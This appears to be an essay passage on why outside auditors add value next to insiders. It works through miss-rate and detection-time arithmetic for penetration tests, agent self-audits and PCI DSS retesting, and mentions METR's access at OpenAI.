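An outsider has a clearer advantage in reporting flaws than in finding them. An employee who finds an embarrassing flaw may need approval to report it from the person it embarrasses. An outside firm can publish or resign, though it may also want to be hired again. Rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure address this problem directly, so they would be worth having even if outsiders found no more flaws than insiders.

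Insiders usually have better access and more context. They know which settings changed last week and which old service most people have forgotten. Suppose an outside team can examine half of an environment and catches 90% of the flaws there. It finds 45% of all the flaws, fewer than an internal team that catches 60% across the whole environment. The outside team still adds a lot. If its findings are independent of the internal team's, the two together miss 22% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.55), compared with 40% for the internal team alone.

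The outsiders would contribute even more with greater access. If they could examine everything with the same skill, the two teams would miss only 4%. An investigator's terms of access, such as METR's at OpenAI, can therefore matter as much as who the investigator is.

Insiders can also test continuously. UpGuard's *CA-8*, a security vendor's guide, warns that weaknesses can go undetected for months between annual penetration tests. A simple calculation supports this. If a flaw appears at a random time, tests run at intervals of *T*, and each test has an independent chance *r* of catching the flaw, the average wait before it is found is *T*(1/*r* − 1/2). That is nine months for a yearly test with an 80% chance of catching the flaw, but four and a half days for a daily test with only a 20% chance.

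This case for frequent self-audits, even by a mediocre agent, is strong only if each day's test is a fresh chance to find the flaw, which isn't true of a flaw the agent doesn't recognise. Suppose the agent recognises 70 of every 100 new flaws and never notices the other 30. Daily audits would find the 70 within days, but the 30 would stay open until somebody else looked. A yearly outside test with 80% recall would find those 30 after nine months on average.

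An operator could shorten that wait by bringing the outside testers back after every significant change, which is when PCI DSS already requires a new test, but it is hard to decide which changes are significant. One mistake in a network filter was enough to allow OpenAI's breach in September, and few companies would hire a penetration tester every time someone edits a filter.
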